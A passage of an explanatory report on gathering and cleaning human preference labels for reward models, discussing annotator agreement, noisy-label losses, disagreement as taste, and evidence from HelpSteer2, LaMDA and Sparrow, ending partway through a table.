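- Where five people had rated a reply, only the three closest judgments stayed in.
- At least two people reviewed every annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators it did not trust or who persistently disagreed with others.

Scale AI used about 1,000 annotators, five times as many as before, and κ for helpfulness rose to 0.706. NVIDIA then dropped prompts where the remaining ratings of either reply differed by more than 2 points. This removed about a tenth of the samples and brought κ to 0.791. In all, the two companies discarded about half of the annotations. The final dataset has 10,681 pairs of replies.

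As with HelpSteer3-Preference, the final figures are high partly because of the filtering. If five people flipped coins to choose between two replies, at least three would choose the same one, so keeping the three closest judgments would always give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker for ratings on a five-point scale, and only disputed replies went to five people, but it still applies. The last rise, from 0.706 to 0.791, came only from NVIDIA deleting disagreements, some of which may have been honest differences of taste. The clearer guidelines probably account for part of the earlier rise, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the deletions.

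### Did the extra care produce a better reward model?

NVIDIA trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone on HelpSteer2 and three other human datasets. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons, is more than ten times as large as HelpSteer2. Volunteers created Open Assistant. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known answers. The overall score averages the next four columns. The last column covers older preference tests, which NVIDIA reported separately.

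| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 67.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the reward model's performance to the quality of the dataset and the form of its labels. The overall scores are strong evidence that 10,000 pairs can be enough to train a good reward model, but much weaker evidence that careful labelling was the reason it performed well.

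HelpSteer's replies all came from one 43-billion-parameter model, averaged about 500 characters, and answered long business prompts. HelpSteer2's replies came from several generations of models and from people, averaged about 1,500 characters, and mostly answered prompts that ChatGPT users had shared. The two replies in each HelpSteer2 pair came from different sources. That variety alone could have taught the reward model a great deal. HH-RLHF also records only which reply annotators preferred, while the HelpSteer2 model learned to predict five separate ratings. The models trained on the three rival datasets also used training settings that NVIDIA had chosen for HelpSteer2.

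The reasoning column is another reason for doubt. It consists of mathematics and code, and NVIDIA had tried to filter code out of HelpSteer2 because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge it. Careful annotation of code therefore can't explain HelpSteer2's 36-point lead over HelpSteer, although what the model learned about correctness elsewhere may have carried over. HelpSteer2 tied for last on ordinary chat.

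RewardBench has also become less informative. A larger backbone trained on HelpSteer2 reached 92.0% in June 2024, and the benchmark is now nearly saturated. It has known artifacts too, so a model can get some pairs right from superficial differences between the replies.

A direct test of cleaning would train one reward model on the raw judgments and another on the cleaned ones, with the same prompts and replies. Stiennon and colleagues did something close to this. They found that labels annotators had marked as less confident were less useful than the others, but including them still worked better than leaving them out. Dropping the work of annotators with poorer agreement didn't help either.

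This may be because, under the attention model, even an annotator with η = 0.5 is right 72.5% of the time. As a rough guide, the information in a label grows with the square of how far its accuracy exceeds 50%, so each of this annotator's labels carries about 40% as much information as one from an annotator with η = 0.8. The team therefore has good reason to give the next 200 comparisons to someone else, but little reason to discard the last 200, which it has already paid for, unless the mistakes follow a pattern that the reward model could learn. Stiennon and colleagues fired their weakest annotators but trained each reward model on all the labels collected up to that point.

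### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Annotators can also hand the judging to a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two described dismissals for using AI, and one of them said it happens all the time. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this.

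Those accounts include no rate, and the available estimates mostly concern written answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a chatbot. This is a share of researchers rather than workers, and it probably misses cases that nobody spotted. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in the survey. In earlier studies cited in the paper, an estimated 30% to 40% of workers used chatbots for such tasks.

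Researchers mostly noticed a familiar style or an implausibly fast answer. Few used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. One of the documents Cox obtained bars reviewers from using detectors and tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of any single clue. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, since people who know the signs can hide them.

A bare choice between two replies has no writing style that could reveal chatbot use. Hidden test questions don't help much either, because the best ones have clear answers, which a good chatbot will usually get right, especially if a reward model selected the questions. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead look for information that a chatbot could not have supplied. They first ask a chatbot to judge the same comparisons and group the comparisons by its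 answers. Within each group, an annotator's score is how often they agree with another annotator on the same comparison, minus how often their answer to one comparison matches the other annotator's answer to a different one.

Suppose that on comparisons where the chatbot chose reply A, careful agents always agree with each other, choosing A 70% of the time and B the rest. Two careful agents match 100% of the time on the same comparison and 58% of the time on different ones (0.7² + 0.3²), so their score is the difference, 0.42. An agent who copies the chatbot always answers A, which matches a careful agent 70% of the time in both cases, for a score of 0. An agent who flips a coin also scores 0.

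In simulations on two datasets of subjective labels, this was the most robust method that Zhang, Pang and colleagues compared for mixed groups of annotators. It works best when the team and the cheating annotator use the same chatbot, and it may miss someone who reads the replies and then blends their own view with the chatbot's. It also needs several judgments per comparison, so the support team could apply it only to its test set and third round. The method has less to measure as chatbots come to agree with careful annotators more often.

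Letting annotators use a chatbot openly can bias their labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled subjective material, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made annotators more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. Models scored much higher when tested against those labels than against labels people had made unaided. If the support team's agents see a chatbot's verdict before judging the 500 test comparisons, the reward model's measured accuracy could rise without the model improving.

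Boredom is part of the problem. The contractor who lost a job for using AI told Cox that the work brought no joy. Another, who has worked for several AI companies, said they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst reply. Hidden questions would catch that person quickly. Support agents have more reason to take care, because they will have to work with the assistant they are training. A manager can limit labelling to an hour or two a day. The manager could also ask for a one-sentence reason on every tenth comparison and discuss these reasons with each agent.

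## Deciding what to do when annotators disagree

Annotators who pay attention and follow the same guidelines still sometimes judge the same replies differently. OpenAI's screened contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the support team's agents may agree no more often. The team can use the majority label, delete the disputed comparisons, adjust the loss to allow for wrong labels, or train a reward model that predicts disagreement. The best choice depends on how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from differences of opinion.

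### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same verdict. Two people flipping coins already reach 50%, and on a graded scale raw agreement treats a near miss like a flat contradiction. Quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ, the "weighted κ" that NVIDIA uses, deals with both problems:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

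Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of items that the first annotator rated $i$ and the second rated $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each annotator kept the same overall mix of ratings but assigned them independently of the other. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the difference between ratings is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

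Suppose two agents rate 100 replies from 0 to 2:

| | Second agent: 0 | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| First agent: 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| First agent: 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two agents agree on 60 replies and differ by one point on the other 40, so the numerator is 40. Chance would produce 48 one-point and 18 two-point disagreements, so the denominator is 48 + 4 × 18 = 120, and κ is 0.67. If the team deletes half the disagreements, five from each cell that contains them, κ rises to 0.80 even though the agents' judgment hasn't improved. The new figure describes only the remaining replies and overstates how well the agents will agree on the next hundred.

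Filtering out disagreement can raise published agreement figures in the same way. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people per comparison for a verdict from −3 (first reply much better) to 3 (second reply much better), with no option for a tie. Agreement (κ) on the raw verdicts was 0.489. Keeping only the three closest verdicts, and dropping comparisons where even those spanned more than two points, raised it to 0.843. A comparison with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, first lost the −3 and was then dropped because the other three spanned four points. Also dropping comparisons whose average rounded to zero raised κ to 0.878.

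*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed HelpSteer2 with the deleted ratings restored. Annotators' agreement on which reply they preferred had a κ of 0.389, compared with the 0.791 NVIDIA published for helpfulness ratings. The two figures measure slightly different things, but agreement among new annotators would probably be closer to the lower one.

κ can also look bad for an innocent reason. After all the filtering in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues still had a κ of only 0.43 for coherence. Nearly every reply was coherent, so most ratings were close to the maximum, and chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement.

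### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each annotator finds it with the same probability $p$, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73, \qquad (2p-1)^2 = 2 \times 0.73 - 1 = 0.46, \qquad p \approx 0.84.$$

If annotators choose between two labels and make errors independently at the same rate, 73% agreement between pairs implies that about 16% of the labels are wrong, not 27%. A majority of three annotators is then right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 93%, where $p \approx 0.84$ is the probability that one annotator is right.

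To compare many 84% labels with fewer 93% labels, the team needs a measure of what a label is worth. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, supply one. They study direct preference optimization (DPO) when a share $\varepsilon$ of labels point the wrong way. With a suitably corrected loss, the error is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. Since $1-2\varepsilon$ equals $2p-1$, the bound for $n$ noisy labels is the same as for $n(2p-1)^2$ clean ones. A label's worth is then $(2p-1)^2$, which is 0.46 for a single judgment here.

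| | 6,000 comparisons judged once | 2,000 comparisons judged three times |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each label | 84% | 93% |
| Worth of each label | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Total, in clean labels | 2,760 | 1,480 |

With the 4,500 judgments that the support team has left for training, the totals are about 2,070 for single judgments and 1,110 for majorities of three. Single judgments give the higher total at every level of accuracy in this model, because a majority of three uses three judgments but is worth at most 2.25 single labels, a limit it approaches as $p$ falls towards 50%.

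This changes if the dialogue itself is expensive. Let producing one dialogue with its two replies cost as much as $c$ judgments. Judging three times is the better use of money when

$$\frac{0.74}{3+c} > \frac{0.46}{1+c},$$

which requires $c$ to exceed about 2.3. At five minutes a judgment, that is roughly 11 minutes of work. A router complaint from the logs with two machine-written drafts costs far less than that, so one judgment is enough. If a senior agent spends half an hour writing a case about a medical alarm, three colleagues should judge it.

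Experiments on other kinds of labels mostly support collecting one label per item. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that this is best for their training method when items are free and annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. In their image-recognition experiments, one label per item was also best at much lower accuracy. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used 12,000 annotations on each of four language tasks. Labelling 12,000 examples once beat labelling 4,000 three times with every model they tried, though by modest margins, such as 81.5 against 80.4 for detecting offensive language.

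Chen and colleagues also tested a compromise. They labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the largest loss. On average, this did slightly better than labelling everything once. It scored 81.6 for offensive language, and 59.1 against 58.7 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the same proportions, the support team would label 3,750 comparisons once and send the 375 with the largest loss to two more agents. A large loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the reward model has not yet learned something the agent knows.

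### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. If annotators instead always agree on 46% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 54%, because the replies are equally good, raw agreement is still 73%, but a majority of three is no more accurate than one person. Three judgments per comparison can't distinguish these two cases, because about 60% of the triples would be unanimous in both. A fourth judgment makes it possible to tell them apart, since two-two ties would make up 11% of comparisons if all were equally hard and 20% if annotators were guessing on 54% of them.

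The formula also overstates accuracy when annotators share a mistake, because they then agree on the wrong answer.

Besides producing cleaner labels, overlapping judgments show which agents keep disagreeing with colleagues, although Khetan and colleagues found a way to estimate this from single labels. They train a model on all the labels, measure how often each annotator matches its predictions, and retrain it with more weight on the annotators who match more often. This requires a decent model and many labels per person. With twelve agents and 375 labels each, a reward model that is right about 70% of the time would give only a rough estimate of each agent's reliability.

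Having several annotators judge the same items is more important for the test set than for the training set. With these error rates, a perfect reward model would agree with only 84% of single judgments and 93% of three-person majority votes. A model that is right 75% of the time would agree with 67% of single judgments and 72% of majority votes. Without some repeated judgments, the team couldn't tell how much of a model's shortfall came from errors in the labels.

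Three votes also indicate how reliable each label is. Under the equal-error model, a unanimous label is right 99% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right 84% of the time, the same as a single annotator. Giving unanimous labels more weight would raise the value of 2,000 triples from 1,480 clean labels to about 1,530, still far short of 2,760.

The rule is also too simple because it gives a label the same worth in a large dataset as in a small one. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents for five tasks with two possible answers. A budget of $64 or less was best spent entirely on weak labels, one between $256 and $1,024 on a mixture, and one above $1,024 entirely on good labels. The amounts won't carry over to a support line, but the results suggest that a team with very few labels should favour quantity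 and worry more about quality as the dataset grows.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, measured how labeling errors affect two kinds of reward model. They simulated annotators with gold reward models that picked the better reply with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in gold score. A lower $\beta$ produces more errors, which fall mainly on pairs with similar scores. The first kind of reward model was trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The second was a classifier trained to label winning replies as good and losing replies as bad, ignoring how they were paired, and its log-odds served as the score.

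With 40,000 labels, Sun and colleagues varied the error rate from 5% to 38% and used each reward model to choose the best of 500 replies. Bradley–Terry models did better than classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. In a second experiment, they fixed $\beta$ at 1 and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. The classifiers did better at every size.

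At an error rate of 16%, this evidence only weakly favours a classifier for the support team, because both kinds of model were small add-ons to a fixed backbone and the simulated annotators did not differ in taste.

In the same experiments, adding comparisons between replies to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when replies to the same prompt were similar. Replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated annotators made fewer mistakes. Such comparisons would also help determine the otherwise arbitrary constant in each dialogue's scores. But a person may find it much harder than a gold model to judge whether a reply about a router is better than a reply about a bill.

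Another approach keeps the Bradley–Terry model and corrects its loss. If $L$ is the loss for the recorded label and $L'$ the loss for the opposite label, Chowdhury and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With a score gap of 0.5, $L$ is 0.47 when the label matches the ranking and 0.97 when it doesn't. With $\varepsilon = 0.16$, the corrected losses are 0.36 and 1.09. If the true label matches the ranking, annotators record it 84% of the time and the opposite label 16% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.84 × 0.36 + 0.16 × 1.09 = 0.47, the same as the loss from a clean label.

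Label smoothing, the older remedy, uses $(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L'$ and pulls large score gaps back towards a moderate size. The corrected loss widens the gaps to undo the shrinkage that wrong labels cause. In DPO experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's comparisons, with added label errors, the corrected loss beat both smoothing and the uncorrected loss. Chowdhury and colleagues say it also applies to reward models. However, $L' - L$ equals the score gap, so the corrected loss can fall without limit as the gap grows. A large network can memorize a few thousand comparisons, so with a dataset of that size the team would have to stop training early.

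The correction needs a value for $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at 5% to 20% in most real annotation, while *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu and colleagues) cites rates above 20% in many datasets. The support team can estimate its own rate from agreement on the test set, or try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out comparisons.

A single $\varepsilon$ gives every comparison the same chance of a wrong label, whether it is obvious or baffling. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes that chance depend on features of the text. The method alternates between estimating those chances and training the policy, and it predicted preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO on data with this kind of noise. It still assumes that each comparison has a correct answer. If a third of customers like long explanations, a loss of this sort may classify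 their votes as errors and train the model to ignore them.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Zhang and colleagues looked at what annotators actually disagree about. They used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four judgments each, and about 12,000 comparisons from the unfiltered HelpSteer2. Leaving aside disputes in which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these cases and recorded the causes, often more than one per case:

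| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most disagreements involved style or an ambiguous request, and relatively few involved a factual error that an annotator might have missed. The percentages are rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately about what caused each disagreement (κ of about 0.6), but they are evidence against the assumption that every dissenting vote is a mistake.

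Repeating comparisons helps catch careless annotators, and it can also show whether disagreements come from mistakes or from differences in taste. If they come from independent errors, an annotator will repeat an earlier verdict only 73% of the time, no more often than a colleague would agree with it. If they come from firm but opposing tastes, annotators will nearly always repeat their own verdicts while still disagreeing with each other. Some annotators will remember their first answer, so the repeat should come much later.

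Turning a split vote into one label removes the disagreement from the training data, because a two-to-one vote then has the same effect on the loss as a unanimous one. On HelpSteer2, a model that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict averaged ratings scored the two replies 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, and 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one reply and some the other. A policy trained on such scores will learn one side's preference almost as strongly as it learns to avoid clear mistakes.

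Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out whose preferences a reward model follows when annotators disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything, such as the annotator's identity, that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen replies, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each reply wins.

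The reply with the highest score isn't always the majority's choice. Suppose the assistant can send a one-line fix, a fix with a short explanation, or a long explanation. Sixty percent of customers rank them in that order, while the other 40% put the short explanation first, the long one second and the one-line fix last. Customers prefer the one-line fix to each alternative 60% of the time. They prefer the short explanation to the one-line fix 40% of the time and to the long explanation every time, an average of 70%, so the short explanation gets the highest score. If the team never drafts long explanations, the one-line fix gets the highest score instead. The team's choice of drafts then determines which group of customers gets its preferred reply, even though nobody decided that it should.

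Comparisons also don't record how much each user gains or loses from a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the assistant to omit the grants, even though the information matters a great deal to the few who need it. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2, yet responses that include the information lose 80% of their comparisons with responses that omit it. No method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

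### Whether to delete contested comparisons

The case for filtering is that when annotators are evenly split on a pair, its label is close to arbitrary. Wang and colleagues remove comparisons with wide disagreement from HelpSteer3-Preference because such disagreement suggests that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Lin and colleagues' results on pairs with wide score gaps also support using clear-cut comparisons.

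But the two reasons NVIDIA gives call for different treatment. If two agents favor a polished diagnosis and the third notices that it contradicts the customer's line test, the third agent is right. A majority vote would record the wrong answer, and deleting the example would lose one of the most useful comparisons in the dataset. A senior agent who reads the dissenter's reason can correct the label with one more judgment.

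Deleting the comparisons that annotators disagree on is wasteful even if all the disagreement is random error. Of 2,000 comparisons judged three times each, about 810 would split two to one, and their majority labels would be as accurate as single judgments. Dropping them would reduce the dataset from the equivalent of 1,530 clean labels to about 1,160. The reward model would also still have to score contested replies later, without having trained on any. Filtering makes most sense for pairs that a senior agent has read and still can't decide, and those should stay in a separate part of the test set.

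### Keeping the split

The simplest way to preserve disagreement between annotators is to train on every vote. For a two-to-one vote, the loss is then lowest when the model predicts a 67% preference for the majority's choice, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.69. This preserves the split on that pair, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did not teach a Bradley–Terry model to recognize which new pairs were contested.

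Distributional reward models go further by predicting a range of scores for each reply. In the mean-and-variance version, reply A has an average score $\mu_A$ and a spread $\sigma_A$ across annotators, and

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With an average gap of 1, spreads of 0.5 give 92% and spreads of 2 give 64%. Plain votes make the spread hard to learn, because doubling the gap and both spreads leaves the probability unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted the model to the strength of each preference as well, counting a difference below 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. They also trained a classifier to predict how annotators' ratings of a reply would be distributed.

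The table compares these with ordinary reward models on an 8-billion-parameter backbone. "Detection" is the chance that the model ranks a strongly contested pair as more contested than an agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
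| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, plain votes | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with strengths | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The better distributional models detect some disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. A detection score of 0.65 is still too low for deleting comparisons automatically, but it can help decide which ones a person should read first.

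Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread in predicted scores to make a reward model more cautious. They trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness together, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm. A distributional model that ranked replies by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores did so on 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since the same distributional model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32%, when it ranked replies by average score. For a support line, such a rule could hold back advice that most customers like but a few would find disastrous. On matters of taste, however, it would let a small minority veto replies that most people like.

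The support team has too few repeated votes to train a model like this with much confidence. It would take less work to study the disagreements in its test set, where about 200 of the 500 comparisons will probably split two to one. A senior agent can read 50 of these and sort them into missed errors, gaps in the guidelines and differences of taste. The team should correct the labels where annotators missed an error and add a rule where the guidelines have a gap, such as when to ask a question before offering a fix. Where customers want different things, the assistant can ask whether they would like the short version or the full explanation. Agents should then judge later replies with the customer's answer in view, so that the reward model's training data includes the preference.

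## Choosing the form of the label and fitting the model

A support agent who has spent five minutes reading a router complaint and two draft replies knows which draft is better, whether it is good enough to send, and whether the other is useless or merely clumsy. If the label records only which draft the agent preferred, the rest of this information is lost. Since reading takes most of the time, the team can ask a second question about the same drafts in much less time than it would take the agent to judge a new pair.

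| Form of label | What it tells the reward model | What the annotator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | Which reply is better | Pick one of two |
| Choice with strength | How clear the difference is | Pick one of six options, from "A much better" to "B much better" |
| Ratings on attributes | How good each reply is, and in what respect | Give ten ratings per comparison, with HelpSteer2's five attributes |
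| Yes or no on a rule | Whether a reply has one particular fault | Answer once per rule for each reply |
| Written reason | Why the annotator chose it | Write a few sentences |

Ratings measure how good a reply is, while choices only show which of two replies is better. One NVIDIA reward model trained on choices gave benchmark replies scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and those numbers mean little outside a single dialogue. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 mostly produces scores in that range, so the support team could pass a customer to a person whenever the best draft scores below 2. However, a strict agent may give a 2 to a reply that a lenient agent would give a 3. Choices avoid this problem because an agent's strictness affects both replies equally.

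### Yes-or-no labels in LaMDA and Sparrow

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot for which Google used yes-or-no labels. Five annotators judged separately whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a reply received each label if at least three of them said yes. No single question was enough, as shown by an earlier program that scored 70% for sensibleness by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". For safety, three annotators checked each reply against a list of objectives.

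The researchers trained the chatbot itself to predict these labels. Before answering a user, the system dropped drafts with a low predicted safety score and ranked the rest, giving sensibleness three times the weight of specificity or interestingness. The researchers also used the predictions to select 800,000 good dialogue turns for further training. In the largest model, sensibleness rose from 80.2% to 92.8%, specificity from 49.8% to 77.1%, interestingness from 15.8% to 23.2% and safety from 88.0% to 94.6%. Without the labels, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters had raised safety only from 84.8% to 88.0%. The gains reflect the combined effect of filtering, ranking and extra training, so they don't show how accurate the predictions were.

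Thoppilan and colleagues describe their labelled data as modest. It comes from only 6,400 dialogues for quality and 8,000 for safety, but the quality dialogues contain about 61,000 labelled turns (the paper also gives 121,000, perhaps counting the users' turns). With five annotators per turn, that is roughly 300,000 judgments, fifty times the support team's budget.

DeepMind's experiments with its Sparrow chatbot are closer to the team's scale. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice. An annotator received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and marked whether it had. The rule reward model is a language model that takes the dialogue and the rule as input and outputs "yes" or "no" as text to indicate whether the chatbot broke the rule.

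To test whether specific rules help, the researchers took 538 dialogues in which people had tried to provoke particular violations. Two annotators judged each dialogue against each harm rule, and no annotator judged more than five rules per dialogue, to avoid fatigue. The researchers then trained two classifiers on 70% of the dialogues, or about 377. One predicted violations of each rule separately, and the other predicted only whether the chatbot had broken any rule. The rule-by-rule classifier ranked a dialogue with a violation above a dialogue without one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Annotators also agreed more when they judged specific rules than when they judged harm in general (0.53 against 0.37 on a measure that, like κ, corrects for chance).

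The rules may not fully explain why the rule classifier did better. It answered in words, which the backbone could already do, while the general classifier had to learn a new linear head from fewer than 400 dialogues. The test set had only about 160 dialogues, so the size of the gap is also uncertain.

Rules cover only the faults that someone thought to list. In at least 19 of 566 dialogues that people checked for harm in general, they found kinds of harm that no specific rule covered. Sparrow as a whole was not a small-data project, since its preference reward model was trained on about 73,000 comparisons.

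To choose among drafts, Sparrow multiplied a preference score between 0 and 1 by the geometric mean of the rule scores, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$, where $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the reply obeys rule $i$. Averaging dilutes the effect of a serious violation. With 23 rules, a reply with a 1% chance of obeying one of them and a 100% chance of obeying the rest loses only 18% of its score. A minimum score, like LaMDA's safety threshold, works better for faults that should rule a reply out, such as promising a refund the company doesn't offer.

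### Ratings and choices on the same replies

Until 2024, public datasets did not allow a fair comparison between reward models trained on ratings and those trained on choices, because the two kinds of label came from different prompts and replies. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected both for the same replies. Annotators rated each reply on HelpSteer2's five attributes, then recorded which reply in each pair they preferred, how strongly, and why. Filtering left 6,766 training comparisons. All the reward models used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as their backbone.

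The two kinds of label largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two replies had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases, so the preferences recorded some finer distinctions.

A regression reward model learns to predict the ratings by minimizing the squared error. One such model scored 93.0% on RewardBench when trained on helpfulness alone and 92.4% when trained on all five attributes. Wang and colleagues had argued in HelpSteer2 that a separate verbosity rating helps a model distinguish length from quality. The extra ratings may have added little because helpfulness was almost uncorrelated with verbosity (0.06) and strongly correlated with correctness (0.94). A support team can probably collect one overall rating per reply instead of five.

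For the choices, the researchers compared the usual Bradley–Terry loss with two that also use the strength of the preference. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred reply's score minus the other's, and let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

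Suppose an agent calls a reply much better and the model scores it 1 point higher. The plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss keeps pushing for a gap of at least 3 points, although "much better" doesn't imply a gap of that size. The scaled loss is equivalent to including the comparison three times. It also gives the least weight to slight preferences, which annotators are most likely to get wrong.

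| Loss | Trained from the original backbone | Trained from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best model trained only on choices (92.7%) did about as well as the best trained only on ratings (93.0%). Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the label matters less than using all the information in it. Training on ratings and then on choices gave 93.7%. The researchers then multiplied the second stage's weight changes by about 1.5, and the resulting model led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 with 94.1%.

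The second stage helped because the choices contained new information. When the researchers converted the old ratings into choices and trained on those instead, the score was 92.9%, no better than regression alone. Training on choices first and then on ratings gave 92.2%, probably because the model's scores were far outside the range of 0 to 4 when the second stage began.

Differences of less than a point are weak evidence here. For each model, the researchers reported whichever of four saved versions scored best on RewardBench itself, and they tried nearly 30 lengths for the final extension. They also reported no repeated runs, so luck may account for part of the ranking.

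The same experiments provide some evidence for deleting disputed comparisons. Restoring the 10% of comparisons on which annotators disagreed most lowered the combined model's score from 93.7% to 92.7%. Using every judgment as well, instead of only the three closest, lowered it further to 92.3%. However, RewardBench consists of pairs with settled answers, so it doesn't measure what a model might learn from disputed ones.

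### What written reasons added

The annotators' reasons averaged about 100 words, so they take the most work to write of any label in the dataset. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to read both replies, write a reason like an annotator's and then give a verdict. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, slightly below the 90.0% scored by the same model trained to give only the verdict. The researchers suggest that the model can infer why one reply is better more effectively on its own than by following people's explanations. They add that a larger or more structured set of reasons might give a different result.

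A generative reward model can also learn to write assessments without imitating anyone else's. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had a model write eight assessments for each prompt, each ending in scores. They then used reinforcement learning to favour the assessments whose scores were closest to the annotators' labels. The table compares this method with Bradley–Terry training on the same HelpSteer2-Preference data. A node-hour is one hour on a machine with eight H100 processors.

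| | Bradley–Terry | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Llama 3.3 70B | Nemotron 49B, trained for reasoning |
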